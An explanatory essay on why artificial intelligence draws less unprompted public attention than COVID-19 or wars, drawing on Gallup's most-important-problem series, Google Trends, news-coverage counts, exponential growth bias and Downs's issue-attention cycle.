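# Why artificial intelligence gets less public attention than crises such as COVID-19, and what follows from the gap

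## What public attention is and how it is measured

In April 2020, Gallup asked Americans to name the most important problem facing their country, and 45% named COVID-19. In September 2026, 1% gave an answer in the category "advancement of computers/technology", the closest to artificial intelligence in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table. AI rarely comes to mind as the country's top problem, but many Americans are worried about it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held this view in an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. Americans' worries range from lost jobs to extinction risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans.

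The gap is puzzling partly because AI is being compared with COVID-19, and very few subjects have ever reached 45%. In the two decades before April 2020, Gallup had recorded higher figures only for terrorism (46%, a month after the attacks of September 11, 2001) and the economy (58%, in November 2008). Low figures like AI's are common. In September 2026, 30% of Americans named the government or poor leadership and 13% named inflation, while terrorism, national security, crime, abortion and the environment each drew 1%.

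### Attention, concern, salience and unprompted awareness

Public attention is how much people search for, read, share and talk about a subject in a given period. Concern is how worried people say they are when a survey asks them about a named danger. Salience is how high a subject ranks among the things people think of or vote on. Unprompted awareness is the share of people who name a danger in answer to an open question that does not mention it.

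One person can score high on some of these measures and low on others. Suppose a pollster calls Maria, a bus driver in Ohio, in October 2026. When he asks her for the country's most important problem, she names grocery prices and then Congress, so she adds nothing to unprompted awareness of AI. When he asks how worried she is that AI could threaten human survival, she says "very" and means it, so her concern is high. When he asks what will decide her vote, she puts AI behind prices, healthcare, schools and immigration, so its salience for her is low. She also made a dozen searches that month with "AI" in them, nearly all about getting a chatbot to rewrite her CV. A researcher who counted those searches would find plenty of attention to AI but almost none to the danger.

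Maria has not contradicted herself. The opposite pattern also occurs. She might spend a week reading about a celebrity's trial without worrying about it at all.

### Gallup's open question

Gallup asks people, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without offering a list of answers. It first asked this in 1935 and has asked it every month since March 2001, so researchers can compare public attention to a pandemic, a war and a financial crash on one scale. This is the main reason the most important problem question appears so often in research on public attention.

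Gallup's sample is too small to measure small changes in a rare answer reliably. Gallup (2026) interviewed about 1,200 adults by telephone in July 2026 and gives a margin of error of plus or minus four percentage points. That margin applies to shares near one half. For a share near 1%, the margin is under one point, but 1% of the sample is only about twelve people. Mentions of computers and technology moved between 1% and less than half a percent throughout 2026, and changes that small are not good evidence of a trend.

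Respondents may give more than one answer, and Gallup counts each of them, so the totals exceed 100%. The answers add up to 133% for July 2026 and 140% for January. When Gallup groups several categories under one heading, it counts each person only once, so the group's share is smaller than the sum of its categories. In July the separate economic categories add up to about 31%, but 28% of people named at least one of them. A subject's share therefore depends on how broadly it is defined. In November 2008, 58% of people named the economy in general, while 77% named at least one economic problem.

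Sorting replies into categories takes judgement. Gallup's table has no category for AI, so a reply that AI will take the respondent's job could plausibly be counted under computers and technology or under unemployment, and a fear of AI weapons could be counted under national security. Gallup's coding procedures have also changed over the years, so it has no comparable figures for inflation in the 1970s, when inflation was probably a leading worry. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2015), in *Gallup's Most Important Problem Data Codebook*, recode the same replies under the scheme of the Policy Agendas Project, an academic effort to track which subjects governments and publics take up.

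The word "today" matters more for AI than for most subjects. As Gallup acknowledges, the question does not measure concern about problems that may become important later. Few Americans name climate change as today's main problem, but it goes to the top of the list when pollsters ask which problems the world will face in the future if nobody acts. Similarly, a respondent who expects AI to cause a catastrophe in 2035 can honestly name inflation as today's main problem. The words "this country" narrow the question further, since a threat to all humans is not especially an American problem. American answers also do not represent the world's. Gallup put a version of the question to people in 107 countries in 2025, and according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), only eight countries besides the United States ranked politics first.

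Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested experimentally whether answers to open-ended questions reflect respondents' important concerns and concluded that, on balance, they do. By Geer's account, pollsters came to prefer closed questions because open answers are expensive to code, not because they had proved a poor guide to opinion.

Healthcare does not fit that conclusion well. Word & Brown's *Healthcare Tops U.S. Domestic Concerns as Overall Worry Declines, Gallup Finds* (2026) reports that it ranked first among domestic worries in a Gallup survey. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) lists it with the economy and the Iran war as voters' top priorities in October 2026. Yet only 3% of Americans named healthcare in response to the open question in March, April and September. People evidently can care a good deal about something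 that does not come to mind in the first few seconds of a telephone call. AI's 1% is therefore weak evidence that people are indifferent to AI, and better evidence that other things come to mind first.

### Questions that name the danger

A prompted survey item names a subject and asks for a reaction. It picks up worries that an open question misses, but it also makes agreement easy, because respondents can say they are very worried about ten things in a row without having to choose between them.

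Offering people a list of answers can greatly change how they respond to a poll. *Other Problems with Polls*, a page on survey methods, cites a study by Schuman and Presser that asked what children most need to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on the list, 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% gave that answer when there was no list. Few subjects show a gap that wide. After the American election of November 2008, the Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their choice of president, giving one group a list of issues and another group none. QuestionPro, a survey-software company, reports that 58% picked the economy from the list and 35% named it unaided.

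Pew's 35% is also well below the 58% who named the economy in Gallup's poll the same month. Both questions were open, but Gallup asked about the country and accepted several answers, while Pew asked about the respondent's own vote and wanted one answer. Polls from 2026 differ in a similar way. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) puts inflation first, where it has been for four years, while Gallup's respondents put the government far ahead of inflation. YouGov reports the issue most important to Americans and Gallup reports the country's most important problem, so a voter who despises the president can more readily name the government in answer to Gallup.

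Pew Research Center warns that the choice, number, description and order of the options on a list can also influence people's answers. Politics affects the answers too. According to Word & Brown, average concern among Republicans across the issues on Gallup's worry list fell to 30% in 2026, from 53% in the last year of Joe Biden's presidency, while among Democrats it stood at 51%. The underlying dangers are unlikely to have changed so much for only one party, so some of the worry people report probably reflects their opinion of whoever holds office.

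For AI, the two kinds of question give very different results. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) found that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. That question covers only workers and concerns jobs rather than survival, so one cannot simply subtract the 1% from the 27%. The best comparison would come from asking the same people both kinds of question, with the open one first so that the later questions cannot suggest an answer. An Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 1,381 registered voters in early October came close. In its list of tables, the open question on the most important issue is third and the first question on AI is twenty-eighth.

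### Searches and news stories

Surveys record what people tell an interviewer. Google Trends, a public tool, records something they do. Google takes a sample of searches, divides the number on a subject by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the result from 0 to 100. For a weekly series on a single subject the calculation is roughly this:

index for a week = 100 × (subject's share of searches that week ÷ subject's highest weekly share in the period)

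A score of 100 therefore marks the subject's own peak, whatever its size. Suppose that at their peaks one subject accounts for 1,000 of every million searches and another for 10. Both reach 100 on separate charts, but on a shared chart the smaller one never rises above 1. Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends* shows the scale shifting this way when the user adds a second term. If interest in AI "hit 100", we can't tell whether it came near interest in COVID-19 unless the two were on the same chart. Because the index uses shares, it can also fall while searches for a subject rise, if total searches rise faster.

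Google Trends can also mislead in smaller ways. Google shows rarely searched terms as 0 and adds random noise to protect privacy, so an apparent spike in an obscure phrase such as "AI extinction" may be meaningless. The data excludes the internal searches made by Google's own AI Mode and AI Overviews. It also excludes questions that people ask a chatbot instead of a search engine, which is a growing problem for measuring interest in AI in particular. *Google Trends Data*, a methodological note on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that comparisons between countries are not valid where the series has been normalised country by country. Adobe Illustrator, a drawing program whose initials are AI, also had to be removed from the note's topics related to artificial intelligence. Google itself cautions that the tool is not a scientific poll, and that a spike shows only that many people searched for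 a subject "for some unspecified reason", so searches prompted by fear look the same as those prompted by curiosity or homework.

The remaining common measure is the share of news stories. A researcher chooses a set of outlets, counts their stories on a subject and divides by all the stories they published. A search for "artificial intelligence" will include reports on chipmakers' share prices, and a search for "extinction" will miss articles that discuss the same danger without using the word. A front-page investigation and a three-line agency item may each count as one story. The larger problem is that this measures what editors publish, and readers may take in little of it. The House committee hearings on the January 6 attack on the Capitol drew a great deal of coverage in the summer of 2022, but so few people named the subject as the top problem that Gallup gave it no category of its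 own.

### Two kinds of spread, and the difference between a risk and an event

A harm can be spread out in time, arriving over years with no definite start, and in space, reaching many places or threatening all of them. The two are independent. A hurricane is concentrated in both, climate change is spread out in both, and factory noise goes on for decades but stays in one neighbourhood.

An acute crisis is a harm that begins at a known time and is felt at once by the people it reaches. A diffuse risk is a possible harm spread over many places and years, with no single event that marks it. COVID-19 reached almost every country within months, so a small geographic extent cannot explain the attention it received. If the pandemic is called "localised" in contrast to AI, the word can only mean that it began at a definite time and that people felt it close at hand, such as when a school closed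 or a relative was in hospital.

A second difference is whether something is still a risk or is already happening. COVID-19 went from a risk to an event for most Americans within weeks, and the share naming it rose from 13% in March 2020 to 45% in April. Abortion followed a similar path on a smaller scale in 2022. Mentions rose to 5% in May, after the press reported a leaked draft of the Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs*, fell back in June, and reached a record 8% in July, after the court ruled.

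Setting extinction risk from AI beside COVID-19 in April 2020 thus compares a risk with an event. A better comparison would be with the risk of a pandemic as Americans saw it in 2019, before anyone had fallen ill. But AI is already an event for some people, such as a worker whose employer has replaced her with software. Gallup puts her answer in the same category, computers and technology, as the answer of someone who fears human extinction.

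Researchers and commentators offer several explanations for low attention to a danger like this one, and the explanations predict different things:

- Distance: a danger that feels far off in time, in space, in social closeness or in likelihood draws little attention, so attention should grow as people come to feel it nearer.
- Competition for attention: wars, prices and elections crowd AI out, so attention should grow when they recede, even if nothing about AI changes.
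- Dread: people attend to a danger that they can picture with horror, so a vivid enough picture should work even without a disaster.
- Lack of events: attention follows sudden, visible harms, so it should stay low until AI causes one that the public feels, whatever experts say in the meantime.

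## COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021

A little over three months after a report of 27 sick people in one Chinese city, nearly half of Americans named COVID-19 as a problem in a Gallup poll. Public attention then fell, rose and fell again, and often did not follow the course of the pandemic.

### From the first reports to April 2020

Wuhan's health commission announced on December 31, 2019, that 27 people had pneumonia of unknown cause. Searches for "coronavirus" on Baidu, China's largest search engine, jumped from nothing to 127,336 that day, according to *Cross-Country Comparison of Public Awareness, Rumors, and Behavioral Responses*. They fell to 30,504 the next day and stayed low for almost three weeks. On January 20 national health officials confirmed that the virus spread from person to person, and searches climbed to a peak of about three million on January 25, two days after Wuhan began its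 quarantine. Searches then declined, although the epidemic in China was still growing.

Elsewhere attention built more slowly. According to GDELT Project's *Global News Coverage Of Covid-19 Continues To Decline*, serious news coverage worldwide began around January 18, rose faster from February 21 and surged in early March. The United States recorded its first case on January 20, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on January 30 (*COVID-19 Outbreak Management and Vaccination Strategy in The United States of America*). Yet in surveys from late February, people in several European countries put their own risk of infection at 1% or less (cited in Gozzi, Tizzani and colleagues, 2020, *Collective response to the media coverage of COVID-19 Pandemic*).

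Gallup's figure had reached only 13% by early March, after six weeks of reports from abroad and the declaration of an official emergency. That was less than a third of the April peak, when most of the country was under orders to stay at home. This gives some support to the view that a crisis gets attention only once people can feel it. But deaths, school closures and constant news coverage all came within the same few weeks, and two polls can't separate their effects.

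### Gallup's answers beside cases and deaths

The table below pairs Gallup's figures with reported cases. The case figures for April and June 2020 come from a forecasting study, *Comparison of ARIMA, ES, GRNN and ARIMA–GRNN hybrid models*. The later figures are seven-day averages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reported in CDC (2020), CDC (2021) and Becker's Hospital Review's *COVID hospitalizations at highest level since January* (2021).

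| When Gallup asked | Named COVID-19 | New US cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| April 1–14, 2020 | 45% | 32,259 (April 1) |
| May 28–June 4, 2020 | 20% | 23,133 (June 11) |
| July 1–23, 2020 | 30% | 66,945 (July 23) |
| August 2020 | 35% | falling from the July peak |
| February 2021 | 26% | falling from 251,834 (January 10) |
| June 2021 | 8% | 13,997 (about June 9) |
| August 2021 | 26% | 142,006 (late August) |

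Attention usually moved in the same direction as cases, but not in proportion. In July 2020 the country was reporting twice as many cases as in early April, but people mentioned the virus two-thirds as often. The mismatch is partly due to testing, which was so scarce in the spring that most infections went uncounted.

Deaths give a fairer comparison. About 2,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by March 31. By the end of July the total was 152,000, including 25,259 in July, according to Good Morning America (2020). That leaves roughly 125,000 deaths in April, May and June, or nearly 1,400 a day, compared with about 800 a day in July. By this measure the spring was worse than the summer, which makes Gallup's 45% and 30% much less surprising.

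Deaths do not explain the winter poll figures, however. On that winter's worst day for new infections, in January 2021, the United States reported 299,904 infections and 3,844 deaths. Yet *Fewer Americans Cite COVID-19 As Most Important Problem* (2021) reports that only 26% named COVID-19 as the most important problem in February, compared with 35% in August 2020, according to UPI's (2020) report on Gallup's poll. By February, vaccines had arrived and people had lived with the virus for a year. Either could explain the lower figure, as could the political turmoil that January.

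Mentions of the virus fell most sharply between April and the start of June 2020, from 45% to 20%. Over the same weeks, mentions of race relations rose from 1% to 19%, after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd and protests spread across the country. When mentions of the virus recovered in July, Gallup found the increase almost entirely among Democrats, up 14 points to 38%. The parties still differed in April 2021, when Gallup (2021) reported that 27% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans named COVID-19, including independents who leaned toward each party. Both groups were living through the same epidemic, although not always in the same states, so the national figure reflects politics as well as danger. The category is also partly political, since many of the replies Gallup counted under COVID-19 concerned the government's handling of the pandemic.

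Gallup's *Sharply Fewer in U.S. Cite COVID-19 as Nation's Top Problem* (2021) reported that the share of Americans naming COVID-19 as the country's most important problem fell from 25% in March 2021 to 20% in April, 15% in May and a low of 8% in June. Average daily cases had by then fallen 94% from their January peak, so the decline can be explained without assuming that people had become bored with the subject. As the Delta variant spread, the share rose to 12% in July (Gallup, *Coronavirus Ticks Up as Most Important U.S. Problem*, 2021) and 26% in August (Gallup, *COVID-19 Climbs as Most Important U.S. Problem*).

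Even for COVID-19, far more people said they were worried than mentioned it unprompted. In late May 2021, a YouGov (2021) poll for Yahoo News found that 51% of Americans were very or somewhat worried about the virus. Days later, Gallup found that 8% named it. In July 2020, 73% told Gallup (2020) that the situation was getting worse, and 30% named it. A wide gap between concern and unprompted mentions is therefore not unique to AI or to dangers that seem remote, since it also appeared for a disease that had already killed hundreds of thousands of Americans.

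### How much of the news it filled

Researchers who measured news coverage in 2020 got shares from 25% to 47% for the year, mainly because they counted different things.

Krawczyk (2021), in *Quantifying Online News Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, used the strictest test, a search for words such as "covid", "lockdown" and "pandemic" in each article's headline and short description. The articles came from archived front pages of 172 news sites in 11 countries. Between January and mid-October 2020, 25.3% of about 4.5 million articles matched, with each country's share between 20% and 30%. By comparison, Donald Trump appeared in about 15% of articles on American sites, in an election year.

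Counting every article that mentions the virus anywhere gives a higher share. Media Cloud's *2020* (2021), an analysis of 27 million stories from American outlets, found that 37% of the year's stories mentioned the pandemic, with a peak of nearly 75% in spring. By comparison, only a third of stories mentioned the presidential election on election day and the day after. In GDELT's worldwide data, mentions of COVID-19 peaked on March 22, 2020, at more than half of all coverage.

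*The Biggest Story Ever?* (The Economist, 2020) searched the Economist's archive back to 1843 and the New York Times's back to 1851. In 2020, 47% of Economist articles and 46% of Times articles contained "covid-19" or "coronavirus", and in late March four-fifths of Economist articles did. The only comparable word was "war", which appeared in 54% of Economist articles in 1941 and 39% of Times articles in 1918. The comparison is loose because "war" also appears in articles about trade wars and past wars.

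News coverage of COVID-19 fell while the epidemic grew. GDELT describes a steady decline in its share of world news, from the March peak to just over a quarter. Northeastern University's *Pandemic news coverage is falling, but cases keep rising* (2020) compares local coverage in each American state with local cases. In Massachusetts both fell after the spring, but in Arizona local outlets did not increase their coverage at all when cases soared in July. Coverage followed a surprisingly similar pattern across states regardless of local case numbers, surging in March, dipping in late May when reporters turned to George Floyd's killing, and then declining slowly.

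During that same summer, the share of Americans naming COVID-19 rose from 20% to 35%, so public concern and news coverage moved in opposite directions for about three months. People may have been responding to what they saw around them or to how alarming the remaining stories were. In any case, the volume of coverage is a poor measure of public concern.

### Whether a nearby case matters

If people attend to dangers that feel close, a first case in their own state should draw more attention than a case elsewhere. Bento, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence from internet search data shows information-seeking responses to news*, tested this with Google searches in all 50 states and Washington, DC, from January 1 to March 18, 2020. States announced their first cases on different days, which made a comparison possible. In simplified form, their model was:

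log of expected searches = state's usual level + national level that day + effect of being *k* days before or after the state's first case

The national term is the most important in the model because searches for "coronavirus" were rising everywhere. Without it, the estimated effect of each local announcement would include a rise that was happening anyway.

On the day after a state announced its first case, searches for "coronavirus" there were about 36% higher than the model predicted without an announcement, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44%. The effect disappeared within one to two weeks. Searches for "coronavirus symptoms" rose 52%. Searches for "hand sanitizer" rose 35% and, unusually, stayed up. The announcements had no clear effect on searches for quarantine, school closures, face masks or grocery delivery. Searches had not been trending upward in the days before an announcement,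 which makes it more plausible that the announcement caused the jump.

As the effect faded, searches returned to the level the model predicted for that state on that date, which was itself climbing through early March. Ten days after Ohio's first case, people there were still about as interested in the virus as people elsewhere. Some of the effect also crossed state lines, since searches rose after the first case in Washington State and after first cases in neighbouring states. Nearness therefore increased attention briefly, on top of a much larger national rise.

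Chinese data also support this. *Geographic social inequalities in information-seeking response to the COVID-19 pandemic in China* found that searches rose across different regions in the week of January 18–25, as the media reported that the virus passed between people, even though the outbreak was centred on Wuhan. Searches rose again with each later outbreak, but never to the level of the first. The researchers suggest this was because people already knew the basics and had grown used to outbreaks, and because the later ones were milder.

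Gozzi and colleagues compared the influence of news and of case numbers directly. They tracked comments on the discussion site Reddit and views of Wikipedia pages about COVID-19 in Italy, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada. In all four countries both measures peaked before cases did and dropped steeply while cases and coverage stayed high. Case numbers alone predicted attention poorly. A model with two news terms did much better:

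attention = *a* × current news + *b* × past news, with older news counting for exponentially less

For American Reddit comments, *a* was 1.07 and *b* was −0.48. *b* was negative in every country and on both sites, so the same amount of news drew less response when a lot of news had come before it. The model accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation.

Gozzi and colleagues conclude that media coverage mainly drives public attention, but their data could also be explained by editors publishing what readers are already clicking on. Also, someone who read about the symptoms on Wikipedia in March had no reason to look them up again in May, even if they were just as preoccupied with the virus. This is partly why searches and page views fade faster than Gallup's answers.

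Nearness also affected news coverage. After Italy's first death, in February 2020, about 74% of the places Italian outlets mentioned in their coverage were in Italy. An outbreak at home can therefore draw people's attention through the news as well as through a sick neighbour, and it is hard to separate the two effects in studies of search data.

### Exponential growth bias

Early in an epidemic the numbers look small, and this may have helped to delay attention. Suppose a country has 100 cases and the number doubles every three days. Thirty days contain ten doublings:

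cases after 30 days = 100 × 2^(30/3) = 100 × 1,024 = 102,400

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, usually by treating it as closer to a straight line than it is. If 100 cases double every three days, there will be 3,200 after 15 days and 102,400 after 30, with half of that final total appearing in the last three days. Someone who sees the first 100 cases become 200 and expects another 100 every three days will predict only 1,100 after 30 days.

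Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 students at Swiss universities on March 25 and 26, 2020, after Switzerland had closed its schools and most of its shops. The students, none of them in scientific or technical fields, read about a country with 974 cases and answered without a calculator. One group read that cases grew by 26% a day and had to estimate how many there would be in 30 days. The right answer was about a million, but the median answer was 15,000, and 90% guessed too low. A second group read the same growth rate described as a doubling every three days. Its median answer was 256,000, and 67% guessed too low.

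Asking about time instead of case numbers helped far more. When the students had to say how long the country would take to reach a million cases, their median answer was exactly right, at 30 days. Asking about time also helped them judge the benefits of social distancing. Slower growth would have prevented about 985,000 cases, but the median guess in the daily-growth group was 8,600. When students who saw doubling times were asked how much time the country would gain, their median answer was 50 days, which was correct.

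*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments run in the United States in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 46%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. In the second, some participants first read three sentences explaining that people tend to forget how the virus speeds up, and that cases were doubling every three days. They made better estimates than the other participants and supported social distancing more. In the third, everyone saw the doubling time, but one group worked up to a 15-day forecast in three-day steps. That group's forecasts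 were 173% higher, and its members were more willing to support distancing and a lockdown.

The effects on support were statistically significant, but not strongly so (p = 0.019 and 0.024). More importantly, all of these experiments took place when the virus already dominated the news, not in January, when it received little attention. They also measured estimates and opinions about policy rather than attention. Exponential growth bias is a plausible but untested explanation for the slow start in attention. It is also hard to apply to extinction risk from AI, which has no case count for people to extrapolate incorrectly.

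### The issue-attention cycle

Long before COVID-19, the economist Anthony Downs offered a general account of why attention fades. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that public interest in most American domestic problems follows a cycle of rising interest and then boredom, which he called the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

1. Pre-problem: conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public takes little notice.
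2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: dramatic events wake the public up, and people are confident that a solution is near.
3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices, some of them their own.
4. Gradual decline: people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer problem takes over.
5. Post-problem: interest returns only in spasms, although institutions created at the peak often survive.

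The pre-problem stage fits pandemics before 2020 in one respect, since specialists had warned of them for years. But Downs also thought that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards. With COVID-19, Americans noticed in March 2020, and most of the deaths came later.

Alarm came when expected, as mentions of the virus jumped from 13% to 45%. Euphoria is harder to find, and the clearest optimism came a year later with the vaccines, when mentions were already falling. People also discovered the cost quickly, because businesses shut and workers lost their jobs in the same weeks as the alarm. Between April and early June, the share naming an economic problem rose from 13% to 19%.

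Downs's account fits the decline in attention best. He expected another issue to cause alarm as an older one faded, and the sudden rise in attention to race relations in June 2020 matches this closely. Media Cloud found George Floyd's name in 36% of American news stories on May 31. The fall in news coverage during the summer surge also looks like the boredom he described. The strong recovery in attention does not fit his account, because a public that had simply lost interest would not have responded so strongly to rising cases. Mentions rose by 15 points between June and August 2020 and by 18 points between June and August 2021, each time after cases had climbed.

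Downs did not claim that every problem goes through the cycle, so some of the mismatch with COVID-19 does not count against his theory. The problems that do go through it tend to hurt a minority, usually under 15% of the population, to arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and to lack anything intrinsically exciting. COVID-19 fails the first condition because it disrupted almost everyone's life. AI arguably fits all three better than COVID-19 did, because the people it has harmed so far are a minority and many others find it useful. If so, a burst of public alarm about AI could fade even if the danger remained.

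Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested Downs's account and found that governments' organisational activity on an issue was highest when public concern peaked or just after. By Downs's reasoning, problems that have been through the cycle should also keep a higher average level of attention than those the public has yet to discover. Gallup's current numbers show little sign of this for pandemics.

### Pandemics before 2020 and now

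Krawczyk's data show roughly how little pandemics featured in the news before COVID-19. The study tested the accuracy of its keywords, which included "pandemic", on 21.7 million front-page articles from 2015 to 2019. They matched 7,375, or about one article in 3,000, and most of those were about other kinds of lockdown, chiefly because of guns. This understates interest in infectious disease, because an article about Ebola or Zika that didn't use the word "pandemic" would not match. But it suggests that news sites rarely put the general risk of a pandemic in a headline.

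Some earlier outbreaks drew short bursts of attention. Gozzi and colleagues cite research on swine flu in 2009 and Zika in 2016 that found the same spikes in attention following the news. During the Zika epidemic, interest rose and fell together across American states, regardless of each state's risk. The 1918 influenza received little press coverage, although it killed far more people than COVID-19 had by the end of 2020. In the Economist's count, the scale for the share of articles mentioning flu goes up to only about 10%, while 39% of Times articles in 1918 mentioned war.

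Public attention to pandemics has since fallen back to almost nothing. In September 2026, Gallup found that fewer than 0.5% of Americans named diseases or viruses as the country's most important problem, compared with 1% who named computers and technology. That difference amounts to a handful of respondents in Gallup's small sample, so it doesn't show that AI now worries people more than pandemics do. But both get little attention, so AI is clearly not being singled out for neglect.

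These figures support the view that pandemic risk in 2019 is the fairer comparison for extinction risk from AI. On that comparison, most of the gap between 45% and 1% needs no explanation specific to AI. The low attention to pandemic risk in 2019 was not evidence that the risk was small.

The comparison is imperfect. AI risk should be harder to imagine than a pandemic was, because pandemics had happened before and many people remembered swine flu, while no AI system has ever come close to killing everyone. But people use AI every day and often read about it, so they have far more occasions to think about its dangers than they had to think about an unknown virus. The comparison also covers only unprompted awareness. Comparing concern would require knowing how Americans in 2019 answered a direct question about the threat of a pandemic.

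Americans no longer have difficulty imagining a pandemic, since almost all of them lived through one, but in 2026 they still hardly ever name disease as the country's main problem. Direct experience raised attention enormously for about two years, but attention fell once the emergency had passed. If AI causes a disaster that people survive, attention to AI may well follow the same course.

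## Wars, from Iraq to Ukraine and the Middle East

A war is an acute crisis for the people who live through it, but a definite place and starting date aren't enough to hold the attention of people elsewhere. In Gallup polls, Americans have named some recent wars much less often than they named COVID-19. Since 2001, the peaks for attacks and wars have ranged from 8% to 46%.

| Conflict | Peak share naming it | Later share | How it reached Americans |
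|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism after September 11 | 46% (October 2001) | under 0.5% (August 2026) | Attack at home |
| Iraq war | 38% (February 2007) | 24% (February 2008) | American troops fighting and dying |
| Russia and Ukraine | 9% (March 2022) | 1% (July 2022) | News, fuel prices |
| War in the Middle East | 8% (April 2026) | 4% (October 2026) | American strikes on Iran, fuel prices |

### American lives and American troops

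The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. The Iraq war was fought thousands of miles away, but more than 3,000 American soldiers had died in it by early 2007. Attention peaked that winter, almost four years after the invasion, so the outbreak of the war cannot explain it. Ipsos' *The Associated Press Poll* (2008) shows mentions of war rising from 24% in October 2006 to 38% in January 2007. The January survey ended on the day President George W. Bush announced that he would send more troops.

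The United States has also been fighting Iran since February 28, 2026, when American and Israeli forces attacked the country. The share of Americans naming war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February to 5% in March and 8% in April, according to Gallup (2026). The April figure was still only about a fifth of the Iraq figure, so being at war is evidently not enough to make the war a country's main public concern. The Iraq war involved well over 100,000 American soldiers on the ground and years of casualties, while the Iran war opened with strikes on nuclear sites and other targets.

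Some of the difference may come from people who blame the president for the war and name the government instead of the war. In late March 2026, 61% of Americans disapproved of the strikes, according to Ipsos' *Economy and foreign conflicts now public's top two issue concerns* (2026). In April, 28% named the government or poor leadership, compared with 11% in November 2007.

Pollsters with broader categories recorded higher figures for the war. In the same Ipsos poll, 14% named war and foreign conflicts as the top problem, up from 1% in February. Napolitan News Service (2026) used an AI tool to sort voters' open answers in mid-April and found 28% of Democrats in a category that combined Iran, foreign policy and war. Question wording also affected the figures for Iraq. In October 2007, 33% of Americans named Iraq as the country's most important problem. *More Americans Saying the Economy Should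 Be Top Priority* (Carroll, 2007) reports that 62% named it that month when Gallup asked for the "one or two issues" that the president and Congress should deal with first.

The United States had no troops in Ukraine, and although most American voters followed the war there, few Americans considered it their country's main problem. Gallup's *What We Know About American Public Opinion and Ukraine* cites a Wall Street Journal poll from March 2022 in which 89% of American voters were following events in Ukraine very or somewhat closely. That same month, only 9% named Russia and Ukraine when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. In the Journal's poll, twice as many voters chose inflation as chose Ukraine as the top priority for Congress and the president. Americans were not indifferent to the war, however, since large majorities backed sanctions on Russia even when pollsters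 reminded them that prices might rise.

The war in Gaza had even less effect on Americans' priorities. YouGov (2023) asked people to name their most important issue just before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and again the week after. The share naming national security rose from 4% to 8% and the share naming foreign policy stayed at about 1%, while inflation remained first at 20%.

### A distant war at the petrol station

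Wars that Americans only read about can still cost them money. Gallup has a separate category for fuel and oil prices, which usually draws 1% of mentions or less unless prices have jumped. It reached a record 25% in June 2008.

Iran's blocking of the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow channel that carries about a fifth of the world's oil, raised the price of petrol in the United States by nearly a dollar a gallon within weeks. Public concern rose more slowly. Gallup's *U.S. Energy Concerns Not Spiking in War's Early Stages* reports that 2% of Americans named fuel prices as the country's top problem in March 2026, and that 35% worried a great deal about energy, the same share as a year earlier. Gallup suggests that many people expected the rise in prices to be temporary. By late April, 13% named energy costs as their own main financial problem, the highest share since 2008, according to Semafor's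 *Americans' concerns about energy prices spike, poll finds* (2026). The share naming fuel prices as the country's top problem reached 7% in October, when 4% named the war itself.

The same thing happened more quickly in 2022. Gallup's *Inflation Dominates Americans' Economic Concerns in March* (2022) shows mentions of fuel prices rising from 1% in February to 4% in March. They peaked at 6% in April. In July, 5% of Gallup's respondents named fuel prices and 1% named Russia.

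Petrol was already expensive before the invasion of Ukraine, so the war did not cause all of that concern. Party loyalty also contributed, since 9% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats named fuel prices that July, under a Democratic president. These figures also leave out people who were affected by petrol prices but answered "inflation". The share giving that answer doubled from 8% in February 2026 to 16% in August.

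When a distant war raises prices, people therefore seem to notice the prices more than the war. Americans readily link the two when pollsters do so first. Pew Research Center's *Gas Prices Are Americans' Top Concern in Iran War* found that 69% were worried about higher petrol prices because of the conflict, more than were worried about any of its other effects. When pollsters don't mention the war, Americans tend to name prices as their concern.

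### Ukraine seen from Tallinn and from Madrid

If nearness matters, Europeans close to Ukraine should give the war more attention than those far away. In September and October 2023, pollsters for the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, asked 15,081 people in 11 countries which of five crises had most changed how they looked at their future: climate change, the war in Ukraine, COVID-19, immigration or global economic turmoil.

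ECFR's *A crisis of one's own* reports that the war in Ukraine came first in Estonia and Poland and tied with climate change for first in Denmark. Estonia, which borders Russia, had the largest share of people choosing the war. The report calls the share in France, Great Britain, Italy and Spain "almost shockingly low". Scaled up to the whole European Union, the results imply that about 50 million of 372 million adults, or 13%, put the war first, fewer than chose climate change, the pandemic, the economy or immigration.

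Geographic distance does not explain every country's answer. Romania shares a long border with Ukraine, but Romanians most often chose COVID-19. Denmark is much farther away. Age also mattered. Among people over 70, 27% chose the war, and ECFR suggests that memories of the Cold War shaped their answers. A Russian attack probably seems more plausible to an Estonian, whose country the Soviet Union once annexed, than to a Romanian or a Spaniard. This would fit psychological distance (how far away something feels) better than physical distance. But ECFR asked about a whole decade, so the answers show which crisis affected people most, not which one they were following that autumn.

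When a later ECFR poll asked Europeans which of the two wars had affected their own country more, 33% chose Ukraine and 5% chose Gaza, according to EU Reporter.

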